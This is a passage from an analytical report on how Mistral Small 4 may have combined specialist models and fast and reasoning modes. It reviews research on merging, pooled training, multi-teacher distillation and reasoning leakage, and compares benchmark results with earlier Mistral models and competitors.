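Averaging does work for some coding agents. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) combined two 8-billion-parameter agents that had practised tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The merged agent completed as many tasks as one trained on all the data together, and the choice of merging formula made no measurable difference. However, the two specialists differed only in the difficulty of their tasks, a much smaller difference than that between Magistral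 and Devstral.

### Training one model on everything

Pooled post-training trains a single model on the tasks of every specialist. One batch might contain mathematics problems, bug reports and requests with strict formatting rules. Each kind of task has its own scoring method, but all the scores feed into a single update of the model's parameters.

The tasks can interfere with each other in that update. Suppose the mathematics problems alone would raise a parameter by 0.02 and the formatting requests alone would lower it by the same amount. If each makes up half of the batch, the parameter doesn't change. If three-quarters of the batch is mathematics, it rises by 0.01, and formatting gets slightly worse. The mixture of tasks therefore helps determine what the model becomes good at, and testing a different mixture requires another expensive training run.

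The amount of interference depends on the subjects. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, training a 4-billion-parameter model only on mathematics raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 57.2 to 61.8, almost as much as training on science did. That fits Mistral's finding that Magistral's mathematics training also improved its coding. But training only on instruction following cut the 4-billion-parameter model's tool-use score from 63.9 to 54.1, though it did little harm to tool use in the 8-billion-parameter model.

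The pooled models followed the same pattern. Mathematics made up only a quarter of the mixture, but the larger pooled model beat the mathematics specialist on AIME 2026, by 47.2 to 39.9, despite seeing fewer mathematics problems. Part of the advantage may come from the pooled run being longer (800 steps against 300). Instruction following, which made up 19% of the mixture, did not benefit in this way from the other subjects. On IFBench, a test of unusual instructions, the pooled models scored 39.8 and 37.9, while the specialists scored 49.0 and 42.8.

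Wang, Long and colleagues' *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) has more encouraging results for pooling. The team trained specialists in the same five subjects from one 4-billion-parameter model. On nine tests, the specialists averaged 60.2 in their own subjects, the pooled model 61.2, and a model distilled from the specialists 61.6. The pooled model scored about two points lower than the coding specialist on both coding tests but was stronger in tool use. Pooling took 58.3% of the computing time needed to train the five specialists and then distil them.

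A developer can avoid choosing proportions by teaching the subjects one after another, but the model may then forget the earlier ones. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering. Its mathematics scores fell during the last stage.

### Learning from several teachers

Multi-teacher distillation uses specialists that a developer has already trained to teach a new model, the student. The student writes its own answer to each task. The specialist for that kind of task, such as the coding specialist for a bug report or the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem, then calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token in the answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

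For each position in the answer, the training tries to reduce:

sum over all tokens v of p_student(v) × log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

This reverses the roles of student and teacher in the formula that Mistral used for Ministral 3, so the largest penalties are for tokens to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher a low one. Some developers reduce computation by scoring only the token that the student wrote, using the teacher's log probability minus the student's as the reward. If the student gives "delete" a probability of 40% and the coding specialist gives it 10%, the reward is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39, and "delete" becomes less likely. If the specialist gives it 80%, the reward is about +0.69.

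The student model learns from its own answers so that it can continue after its own mistakes. Training only on the specialists' finished work would give it few examples of how to recover from an error, such as opening the wrong file. Its feedback is also much more detailed than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a long coding session may get a single score at the end.

Ma and colleagues, mainly at Peking University and the Chinese company Xiaomi, compared this method with the others in a setting close to Mistral's. They trained specialists for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. In the table below, the mathematics and instruction columns each give the average of two tests, and the software column gives scores on SWE-bench Verified. The last column gives the share of the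 specialists' improvement that the single model kept.

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Three separate specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |
| Pooled reinforcement learning | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Task arithmetic | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
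| Copying the specialists' finished answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
| One subject after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Plain average | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 33% |

Distillation did slightly better than pooled training. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 8 more of the 500 problems, but the team tried each problem only once. The team was also testing its own method.

Wu and colleagues found that none of the three main methods scored best at both model sizes. On their 4-billion-parameter model, task arithmetic averaged 63.7, distillation 63.3 and pooled training 62.3. On the 8-billion-parameter model, pooled training averaged 54.6, task arithmetic 53.7 and distillation 53.2. Distillation kept the specialists' skills most evenly. On IFBench, it matched the larger specialist and came within two points of the smaller one, while the other methods lost several points.

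None of the methods seems to have taught the 4-billion-parameter model to solve new kinds of problems. Given 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the starting model solved about as many as the combined models did, although the combined models were more likely to get a problem right on the first attempt. The combined models also did no worse than the starting model on factual recall and long documents, which none of the training had covered.

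### Distillation in large models

Xiaomi used multi-teacher distillation for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), published in January, two months before Small 4, presents the method as an alternative to merging parameters. According to Ma and colleagues, the final model beat the relevant specialist on five of seven tests. On hard competition mathematics problems, distillation raised the score from 76.9 to 84.4, compared with the specialist's 82.6. The model scored slightly below the specialist on SWE-bench Verified and IFBench. On SWE-bench Verified, it improved from 67.8 to 73.4, while the specialist scored 74.2. On IFBench, it scored 66.7 and the specialist scored 68.9.

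*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that Xiaomi's method can reward correct results directly, as well as train the student to imitate its teachers. This may partly explain how the student can beat them. Skills learned from one teacher may also help with another teacher's subject.

Other developers adopted the method during 2026. DeepSeek used pooled reinforcement learning in its previous model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing that stage entirely with distillation from specialists. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a student with seven specialist teachers, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter student with twelve. The method's popularity makes it plausible that Mistral used it too, but most of these reports came out after Small 4.

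Chang and colleagues tested distillation from several specialists on models that read images, and combined it with averaging. Their five specialists handled science and mathematics, general questions about pictures, documents and charts, computer screens, and a robot's physical surroundings. The scores of the best specialist in each subject averaged 70.9. An equally weighted sum of the specialists scored 67.6 without further training, and a short round of distillation from the same specialists raised this to 69.8. On computer screens, which matter for an agent that works from screenshots, the final model scored 78.3, compared with the specialist's 79.7.

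Equal weights worked far better here than in the experiments on text, possibly because two of the five specialists had learned from data on all the subjects before they specialized, so there was less to dilute. A model that Chang and colleagues trained on pooled examples scored 65.9, but it had no reinforcement learning, which puts pooling at a disadvantage in this comparison.

Distillation has a similar problem with proportions. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports experiments at three model sizes in which a student model taught by several specialists did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Feedback from the instruction-following teacher varied several times more than feedback from the mathematics teacher, and it dominated the student's updates. Rescaling each teacher's feedback improved the student, mainly by reducing the instruction-following teacher's influence.

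The choice of teacher also matters. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics but hadn't been trained from the same checkpoint as the student. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5 before this training to 51.6 after it, and to 0.4 with a second version of the training formula. The teacher gave the student's answers such low probabilities that the feedback was almost all negative.

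That is a reason for caution about the simplest account of how Mistral built Small 4, in which Magistral and Devstral were its direct teachers. Mistral did use Magistral Small 1.2 as a teacher for the smallest Ministral 3, but that student was a cut-down descendant of Mistral Small 3.1, so the two were related. If Mistral trained Small 4 from scratch, its old specialists would have been unrelated to the new model. Mistral could have reduced the problem by first training Small 4 on the specialists' written answers, or avoided it by training new specialists from Small 4 itself.

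### What separate teams could have handed over

Cohere's separate teams worked much as Lample says Mistral's do, and Cohere combined their models by averaging. Separate teams suit distillation equally well. Ma and colleagues point out that each team can choose its own training method, and that a failed run delays only one specialist. They also trained new mathematics and instruction specialists from the combined model and distilled those, which raised the share of the gain kept from 94% to 99%.

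Pooled training is also consistent with what is known. The Devstral team has coding tasks, environments to run them in and tests to score the results, and a joint training run could use these without the Devstral checkpoint. Lample's remark about adding future abilities by finding and processing data is weak evidence for this approach.

A team that has built a specialist can supply its parameters, its training tasks or the specialist itself as a teacher, which covers what each of these methods needs. Lample explained how Mistral divides the work, but not which of these the teams passed on. Benchmark scores can't show which method Mistral used either, because good versions of the three methods give such similar results. If Mistral had trained specialists with the same shape as Small 4 and later released them, outsiders could at least test for averaging by checking whether some weighted sum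 of the specialists' parameters comes close to Small 4's.

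## Experiments on fast and reasoning modes in one model

Small 4 is a single model that covers several subjects and can answer either quickly or with long reasoning. Mistral had already seen these two styles interfere in Ministral 3, where adding long reasoning traces to an instruct model's training made it write out its reasoning in ordinary answers. A hybrid might therefore do either job worse than a model trained only for that job.

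The best evidence on combining fast and reasoning modes comes from Alibaba's Qwen team and from university researchers. The Qwen team put both modes in one model, separated them, and later combined them again. The university researchers trained small hybrid models alongside single-mode versions.

### How Qwen3 learned to switch

Qwen3 is a family of open-weight models from 2025 with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), combining the modes meant users would no longer have to switch between a chat model and a reasoning model. Mistral later gave the same reason. The Qwen3 team trained its largest models in four stages.

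The first two stages produced a pure reasoning model. The first trained the model to imitate a small set of checked reasoning traces, and the second used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems whose answers software could check. The second stage raised the 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1.

The third stage, which the team calls thinking mode fusion, added the fast mode. The team trained the model to imitate a mixture of examples with and without traces, marked by a flag in the user's message or the system prompt. In a fast example, the answer began with an empty trace, which is an opening and a closing marker with nothing between. The team used traces that the stage-two model had written, to protect the reasoning skill. The fast examples covered a wider range of work, including translation, creative writing and role-play. Some conversations contained several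 flags in random places, and the model learned to follow the last one.

The fourth stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following the flag. On an internal test in which the flag changes during a conversation, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 88.7 after the third stage, when it had learned to switch modes only by imitation, and 98.9 after the fourth.

Developers can also use the empty trace to enforce the fast mode. Their software can write both markers itself, so the model has to continue with the answer. Small 4's template doesn't do this, so whether the model skips the trace under "none" depends on what it has learned.

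The Qwen team tested the 32-billion-parameter model before and after it gained the fast mode.

| Test | Reasoning, before fusion | Reasoning, after fusion | Reasoning, finished model | Fast, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
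| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| ToolUse (internal test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

The reasoning mode lost 2.4 points on hard mathematics and 2.7 on code, but gained much more in following instructions and using tools. The team accepted the loss for versatility and suspected that training on a broad range of general tasks had weakened the model's specialized skills. If so, the fast mode wasn't really the cause, because a pure reasoning model trained on the same general tasks would have lost points too. The team doesn't report training such a model, so the table shows only the combined effect of the new mode and the new tasks.

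### The split of July 2025

After talking with users, the Qwen team soon "decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" and train separate models to get the best quality, according to a team post that VentureBeat reproduced. Willison (2025) dates the new 235-billion-parameter instruct model to 21 July and its reasoning counterpart to 25 July. A smaller pair followed within the week. In its documentation, the team attributes the return of single-mode models to "input from the community and insights from further research".

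According to Qwen's model cards, the new instruct and reasoning models each scored higher than the corresponding mode of the old hybrid.

| Test | Hybrid, fast mode | Separate instruct model | Hybrid, reasoning mode | Separate reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| GPQA | 62.9 | 77.5 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many fields) | 48.2 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
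| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 84.4 |

These gains are weaker evidence against hybrids than they seem, because Qwen changed more than the split. The instruct model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 12.2 to 54.3. Removing a reasoning mode can't add that much factual knowledge, so much of the improvement probably came from new training data or methods. Qwen also notes that the separate reasoning model reasons for longer than its predecessor, which by itself tends to raise scores on hard problems.

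The instruct models may not have been purely fast, either. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter instruct model from the same series wrote about 445 tokens per answer on graduate-level science questions but 9,932 on AIME 2024 problems, with words such as "wait" and "hmm" appearing about twice per answer. The model had no separate trace, so it reasoned in the answer. If the 235-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, part of its 46-point gain on AIME came from longer answers.

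Junyang Lin, who formerly led the Qwen team, argues in a later essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, that the training data is the hard part of merging the two modes. Customers value an instruct model for short, correctly formatted answers in repetitive work such as labelling or extracting data. A reasoning model needs to explore alternatives and use more tokens on difficult problems. Without carefully chosen data, Lin writes, the reasoning becomes bloated and the quick answers become less reliable and more expensive. He admits that the team "did not get everything right" when it tried to balance merging the modes with improving the quality and diversity of its post-training data.

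His other reason was commercial. Many customers wanted a cheap instruct model for large batches of work and gained little from a reasoning mode. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, similarly concluded at the time that the convenience of serving one model didn't justify the added technical difficulty of hybrid training.

The split between fast and reasoning models didn't last. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports results for several Qwen3.5 models with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 53.4 to 67.0 but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's from 58.6 to 54.0. A later model, Qwen 3.8 Max, has low, medium and high effort levels, and scored 21.1, 26.3 and 24.4 at these levels on data-analysis tasks in *Argo-Bench* (2026). The drop from medium to high is small enough to be chance.

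This return to hybrids suggests that the problems of 2025 were at least partly solvable. It also fits Lin's view that a good merger needs a smooth range of effort and that, ideally, the model chooses how much to use. Small 4 offers only the two extremes of that range and leaves the choice to the user.

### Hybrids and their single-mode twins

A fairer test is to train a hybrid model and two single-mode models from the same starting model, on the same kind of data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 80,000 mathematics examples per version. One single-mode model learned only from answers with reasoning traces, and the other only from answers without them. The hybrid's training data had five answers with traces for every four without.

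| Version | Mode tested | MATH-500 score | Tokens per answer | AIME 2024 score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Reasoning | 86.7 | 4,341 | 33.3 | 12,325 |
| Hybrid | Reasoning | 86.1 | 4,539 | 29.3 | 12,615 |
| Fast only | Fast | 53.1 | 430 | 2.3 | 583 |
| Hybrid | Fast | 77.4 | 2,971 | 5.0 | 854 |

In reasoning mode, the hybrid matched its twin on MATH-500 but scored 4 points lower on AIME, a gap of little more than one problem out of 30. The hybrid was also trained on about 44,000 traces, compared with 80,000 for its twin, so the smaller number of examples could explain the gap, as could interference from the fast mode.

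In fast mode, the hybrid wrote about seven times as many tokens on MATH-500 as the fast-only version and scored 24 points higher. Its answers contained 64,622 words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", while the fast-only version used none. The researchers call this leakage, meaning that the model leaves out the reasoning trace as instructed but reasons in the visible answer instead. On AIME, however, the hybrid used only one such word.

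Leakage therefore makes the fast mode more accurate but also slower and more expensive. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think the hybrid had the better fast mode, but a company using it to label a million support tickets would pay noticeably more.

The released Qwen3 models also leak, though much less. Across the MATH-500 test, Qwen3-8B used 646 of these words in fast mode and 83,703 in reasoning mode. On one geometry problem in fast mode, it left the reasoning trace empty, then interrupted its visible solution with "Wait" and answered 51. In reasoning mode, it gave the correct answer, 113.

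Wang and colleagues also used another language model to judge the fast answers of three Qwen3 models. It found hidden reasoning in 92% to 100% of them. These rates suggest more leakage than the word counts do, perhaps because the judge counted visible working as reasoning. The published example of a test question includes the instruction to "reason step by step", so some of this working was what the user had requested. However, the same judge found no reasoning in the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruct model, so it wasn't classifying every answer as a leak.

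### Training choices that reduce leakage

The 2025 study tested four changes to the training data and its order. Increasing the number of examples from 20,000 to 140,000 made fast answers shorter, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Taking the fast and reasoning examples from different questions also shortened the answers, as did a moderate increase in the share of fast examples.

Training order made a large difference when data was scarce. With 20,000 examples, mixing reasoning and fast-mode examples from the start produced fast-mode answers 2,214 tokens long on MATH-500. Teaching reasoning first and then training on the mixture, as the Qwen team had done, reduced this to 870. The researchers suggest that long traces dominate the training signal when the model has to learn how to reason and when to reason at the same time, but they didn't test this directly.

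Their final recipe used 140,000 examples in two phases. Compared with ordinary mixed training on 80,000 examples, it cut the length of fast answers on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and the number of telltale words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy on that test held steady in both modes. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, leakage also fell sharply, but fast-mode accuracy dropped from 81.0 to 60.6, apparently because the leaked reasoning had been helping the model answer correctly.

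*Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and Bloem, 2026) found that adding fast examples can lower accuracy on hard problems. The study kept the number of reasoning examples at 1,500 and varied the number of fast examples from 375 to 6,000. Averaged over three training orders, accuracy on Olympiad-level problems was 22.4% with the fewest fast examples and 19.9% with the most. Training on reasoning first gave the shortest fast answers on average, as in the 2025 study, but also the lowest average accuracy in both modes.

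All these differences were small. Cao and colleagues also started from Qwen3-4B, which was already a hybrid, and trained only a small set of added parameters on mathematics data. The result is evidence that the proportions matter, but weaker evidence that every hybrid loses a few points.

### Giving each mode its own parameters

*Path-Lock Expert* describes a design of the same name that avoids some of the conflict. Both modes share the attention stage, but each layer has a separate copy of the feed-forward network (the part that processes each token after attention) for each mode. The user's setting selects one copy for the entire answer, whereas Small 4's routers select experts for each token.

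On AIME 2024, the researchers compared this design with an ordinary hybrid trained on the same data from the same 4-billion-parameter starting model. In fast mode, the design raised accuracy from 35.3% to 44.7% and cut answer length from 8,665 tokens to 4,101. Words such as "wait" fell from about six per answer to one in every three answers. In reasoning mode, both models were about 60% accurate. The ordinary hybrid's fast mode was therefore wordier and less accurate than it needed to be, which the earlier twin experiment couldn't show.

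Wang and colleagues also trained single-mode models to compare with the new design, using the base version of Qwen3-4B. The two-path model roughly matched them on MATH-500, scoring 82.4 against their 80.5 in reasoning mode and 64.5 against 64.3 in fast mode. On AIME, it was about a point behind in each mode. Combining both modes in one model therefore need not lower scores much, though this design stores about two-thirds more parameters than an ordinary model of the same nominal size.

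Averaging the twins' parameters produced a model that was too slow for quick answers and too weak for hard problems. It scored 9.3 on AIME, compared with 22.0 for the reasoning twin, and wrote 4,062 tokens per answer, compared with 941 for the fast one. Users would probably notice similar problems in Small 4 if Mistral had combined an instruct and a reasoning version only by averaging them.

### Tests that would reveal a cost in Small 4

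As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of Small 4 for leakage between modes, or a comparison with otherwise identical models trained for only one mode. The experiments on other models suggest what such studies should look for.

| Possible cost | Evidence from other models | Test on Small 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning leaks into fast answers | Small hybrids and, to a lesser extent, Qwen3 | Measure length and count words such as "wait" under "none" |
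| The fast mode is less accurate for its length | The ordinary hybrid in *Path-Lock Expert* | Compare "none" with an instruct-only twin on both accuracy and length |
| The reasoning mode is weaker on hard problems | Qwen3-32B lost 2 to 3 points after fusion and general training | Compare "high" with a reasoning-only twin |
| The model uses the wrong mode | Qwen3-32B made errors until its last training stage | Change the setting during conversations and count the traces |

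Anyone who can run the downloaded model could do the leakage test. When the model writes no opening reasoning marker, vLLM treats all its output as answer text, so leaked reasoning would appear in the visible reply. The questions shouldn't ask for step-by-step work, because the test would then count requested steps as leakage. They should include hard problems, where leakage is most likely.

Such a test could also check whether "none" matches Small 3.2's chat style and "high" matches Magistral Small 1.2's wordiness, as Mistral AI claims. All three models are downloadable, so researchers could give them the same questions and compare the lengths of their answers. The large gap between Small 4's two modes in Mistral's own tests shows that the setting works, but it doesn't rule out leakage. Qwen3-8B's fast answers on MATH-500 still leaked, even though its reasoning answers were more than four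 times as long.

Testing for a loss of accuracy is much harder, because no public model matches Small 4 in everything except the merging. Magistral Small 1.2 differs in size, design and training data, so Small 4 could score higher under "high" even if merging had reduced its accuracy. Outsiders could train one copy of Small 4 further on reasoning traces alone and another on a mixture, but both copies would start out as hybrids, as in Cao and colleagues' study.

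The test would also need many repetitions. If a model gets about 80% of AIME problems right, a single run through the 30 problems has a standard error of up to 7 points from chance alone, far more than the loss in Qwen3-32B. Averaging 64 attempts at each problem, as the Qwen team did, brings the error below 1 point.

Mistral may already have a suitable model for comparison. If it taught Small 4 to reason before adding the fast mode, a checkpoint saved between the two steps would be close to a reasoning-only version of the model. Training that checkpoint further on Small 4's general tasks, with a reasoning trace in every example, would separate any performance lost by adding the fast mode from any lost through broader training. The Qwen team's figures combine the two effects.

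## Benchmark results against the earlier models and competitors

In benchmarks, Mistral Small 4 generally gave better answers than Mistral's separate models when reasoning was on, but the improvement was small and uneven when it was off. These results don't isolate the effect of merging the models.

### Mistral's own results

Mistral published its results mostly as charts. Two charts on the model card compare Small 4 with Mistral's earlier models, and three compare it with competitors. VentureBeat describes Small 4 as close to Mistral Medium 3.1 and Mistral Large 3, particularly on MMLU-Pro, a test of graduate-level knowledge in 14 subjects. This would be a good result for Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters, while Large 3 has 675 billion.

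LLM Stats' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B vs Mistral Small 4* (2026) lists six scores that seem to come from Mistral's charts. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models, provides independent scores for three of these tests. The independent scores below are for Small 4 with reasoning on and come from the copy in Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026).

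| Test | Mistral's score | Independent score |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following unusual instructions) | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 71.2 | 44.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | None |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 63.6 | None |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 78.0 | None |

The IFBench scores are almost identical, and the independent GPQA score is higher than Mistral's, so Mistral doesn't seem to have overstated its model's results in general. Only the AA-LCR score looks far too high. LLM Stats lists 71.2 for both GPQA and AA-LCR, which may be a copying mistake. If so, the GPQA score is probably wrong, because Mistral gives a similar AA-LCR score, 0.72, in the text of its announcement.

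In competition mathematics, Small 4 was only slightly ahead of the models it replaced. Artificial Analysis measured 82.0 on AIME 2025 for Magistral Medium 1.2 and 80.3 for Magistral Small 1.2, according to Design for Online's pages on the two models. Small 4's lead over Magistral Small is about one problem out of 30. On MMLU-Pro, Small 4 scored 78.0, between Magistral Small's 76.8 and Magistral Medium's 81.5.

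On LiveCodeBench, Magistral Small 1.2 scored 72.3 in the independent test and Small 4 scored 63.6 in Mistral's. The lower score may not mean a decline, because LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems and the two testers may have used different sets.

Mistral AI claims that Small 4 with reasoning matches or beats GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on AA-LCR, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025. VentureBeat notes that Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3-Next 80B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku in its direct mode did better than Small 4 on LiveCodeBench.

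Mistral also says that Small 4 wrote 20% less than GPT-OSS 120B on LiveCodeBench. This fits the output lengths in VentureBeat's article, which are 18,700 characters for Small 4 with reasoning on and 23,600 for GPT-OSS 120B. The article also gives 14,200 characters for Claude Haiku and 2,100 for Small 4 with reasoning off. It compares the 2,100 with GPT-OSS 120B's 23,600, but this comparison is less meaningful because GPT-OSS 120B is a reasoning model and its output includes a reasoning trace.

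Mistral claims that Small 4 cuts completion time by 40% and handles three times as many requests per second as Mistral Small 3. These claims are harder to check because the announcement doesn't give the hardware, request length or reasoning setting for either test.

Measurements of Mistral's API in April 2026 don't show a similar gain. Small 4 generated about 120 tokens per second with reasoning off, according to Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Non-reasoning)* (2026), and 142 with it on. Mistral Small 3.2 generated 155, according to Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 3.2* (2026). This doesn't disprove Mistral's claims, because an API's speed depends on its hardware and how many customers share it. The two readings for Small 4 differ by 18% even though both come from the same model. Later readings were higher, up to 179 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)*.

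Users who switch from Small 3.2 to Small 4 with reasoning on will usually wait longer for an answer, regardless of the speed per token. Artificial Analysis tested Small 4 on Mistral's API in late 2026 and measured 1.6 seconds until the first word of the answer with reasoning off and 14.5 seconds with it on.

### Independent scores in spring 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is an average of many tests. Vyas, who compiles benchmark rankings, says the early 2026 version has ten, in four equally weighted groups: agents, coding, general abilities and scientific reasoning.

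Artificial Analysis has since changed the index and no longer gives a current score for Magistral Small 1.2 or Small 3.2, which its page *Mistral Small 3.2* marks as deprecated. The table therefore uses copies of the earlier results that other websites made in April 2026. These match the rounded index scores for Small 3.2 and both modes of Small 4 in the company's launch post, which the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reproduces. A second copy, from May, has the same individual test results for Small 4 with reasoning, but the model's overall score had risen to 27.8 by then.

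| Test | Small 3.2 | Small 4, reasoning off | Magistral Small 1.2 | Small 4, reasoning on | Magistral Medium 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 15.1 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 26.9 | 27 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.5 | 57.1 | 66.3 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 4.3 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 26.4 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 39.2 |
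| Terminal-Bench Hard (agents at a command line) | 6.8 | 10.6 | 4.5 | 17.4 | 12.9 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | 29.5 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 41.2 | 52.0 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 33.5 | 32.8 | 44.4 | 48.2 | 43.0 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 17.3 | 21.3 | 16.3 | 44.7 | 51.3 |

With reasoning on, Small 4 beat Magistral Small 1.2 on every test in the table. Its lead was largest on long documents, customer support and command-line work, and smallest on scientific programming.

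Small 4 was closer to Magistral Medium 1.2, tying with it on the index. It scored nearly 11 points lower on customer support and almost 7 lower on long documents, but higher on science, command-line work and following instructions. Customers could also download Small 4, whereas Mistral had kept Magistral Medium 1.2 on its own servers.

With reasoning off, Small 4 scored 3.5 index points higher than Small 3.2. The improvement came mainly from science, command-line work and long documents. Its scores for following instructions and for expert questions each fell by less than a point.

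The drop on τ²-Bench Telecom was much larger. This test simulates technical support for a phone service, where the agent and the customer both have to take steps to fix a problem. Small 3.2 solved 29.5% of the tasks, while Small 4 solved only 18.4%. A business that used Small 3.2 for a support chatbot had good reason to test Small 4 before switching. Turning on reasoning raised Small 4's score to 41.2%, but made each conversation much more expensive.

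The cause of the fall is unknown. Early versions of vLLM had trouble reading Small 4's tool calls, but at launch only Mistral's own API offered the model, so Artificial Analysis probably wasn't using vLLM. Training on one skill can damage another, as Wu and colleagues found when instruction training made a small Qwen model worse at using tools. Something similar may have happened in Small 4. However, Mistral also changed the network and probably much of the training data, so the fall doesn't prove that merging was the cause.

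Small 4 also generated fewer tokens than Small 3.2 over the whole index, 3.9 million compared with 4.5 million. That is a mildly encouraging sign about leakage, although the total could still include long answers to a few hard questions.

### The conflict over long documents

AA-LCR has 100 questions, each with a set of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens. A typical task is to compare financial figures across several company reports. The documents don't state the answers directly, so a model has to combine information from several places. Artificial Analysis, which created the test, found that people usually answered 40% to 60% of the questions correctly on their first attempt.

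Chance variation can't explain the 27-point gap between Mistral's score of 72% and the independent score of 44.7%, because a single run of 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points.

Mistral's AA-LCR score would be surprisingly good if accurate. It puts Small 4 first among the 13 models in LLM Stats' AA-LCR table, ahead of Qwen3.5 397B and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. Yet Small 4 was 15 points behind a much smaller Qwen3.5 model on the Intelligence Index, and it was behind Magistral Medium 1.2 in the independent AA-LCR results.

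None of the possible explanations is well supported. Mistral AI and Artificial Analysis may have used different prompts, different rules for marking answers correct, or different versions of the model. Mistral AI warns that the 4-bit version does worse on long contexts, but there is no evidence that the company's API was using that version, and 27 points would be a very large loss from compression.

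The test also probably didn't change between the two scores. Artificial Analysis later released AA-LCR 1.1, but Mistral's score is from March and the independent one was online by early April. A version of the index from later in the year still listed the test without the new version number.

Mistral's answer length of 1,600 characters, or roughly 400 tokens, is also odd because it is very short for a model that is supposed to reason at length. Mistral may have counted only the final answers, or the model may have written very short reasoning traces on this test.

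The conflict is unexplained, though Mistral could probably resolve it by publishing the model's answers and its grading method. Until then, the independent score is better for comparing models, because Artificial Analysis tested the others too. Even that score is a big improvement on Small 3.2 and Magistral Small 1.2, which both scored below 18%.

The conflict also weakens Mistral's argument that Small 4 produces much less text than Qwen models for similar AA-LCR scores. If the 44.7% score is correct, Small 4's shorter answers may also have been worse.

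### Coding agents and images

Mistral says Small 4 has Devstral's strengths, but its announcement reports no direct test of this. It gives no score on SWE-bench Verified, where Devstral Small 2 scored 68.0% and Devstral 2 scored 72.2%. It instead reports results on LiveCodeBench, whose programming puzzles the first Devstral report treated as a different kind of work.

Terminal-Bench Hard is closer to what a coding agent does, because the model must complete software engineering, system administration and data tasks at a command line. Small 4 scored 17.4% with reasoning on, well above Small 3.2 and both Magistral models. This is good evidence that it is a better agent than those general and reasoning models, but not that it matches Mistral's coding specialist.

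Vals AI, another independent tester, gives Small 4 an overall score of 29.07% with reasoning on. Its index covers finance and law tasks as well as SWE-bench, so that score can't be compared with Devstral's 68.0%.

There appears to be no published like-for-like comparison between Small 4 and either of the last two Devstral models. Mistral had good reason to publish one if Small 4 had won, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the merged model performed worse. Lample's remark that some work, apparently on coding or tool use, missed the release also suggests this.

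The evidence on images is also thin. In Artificial Analysis' launch post, Small 4 with reasoning scored 57% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with pictures. That was one point above Mistral Large 3 but far below Qwen3.5 122B, at 75%. In late 2026, the best models in Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* reached 89%.

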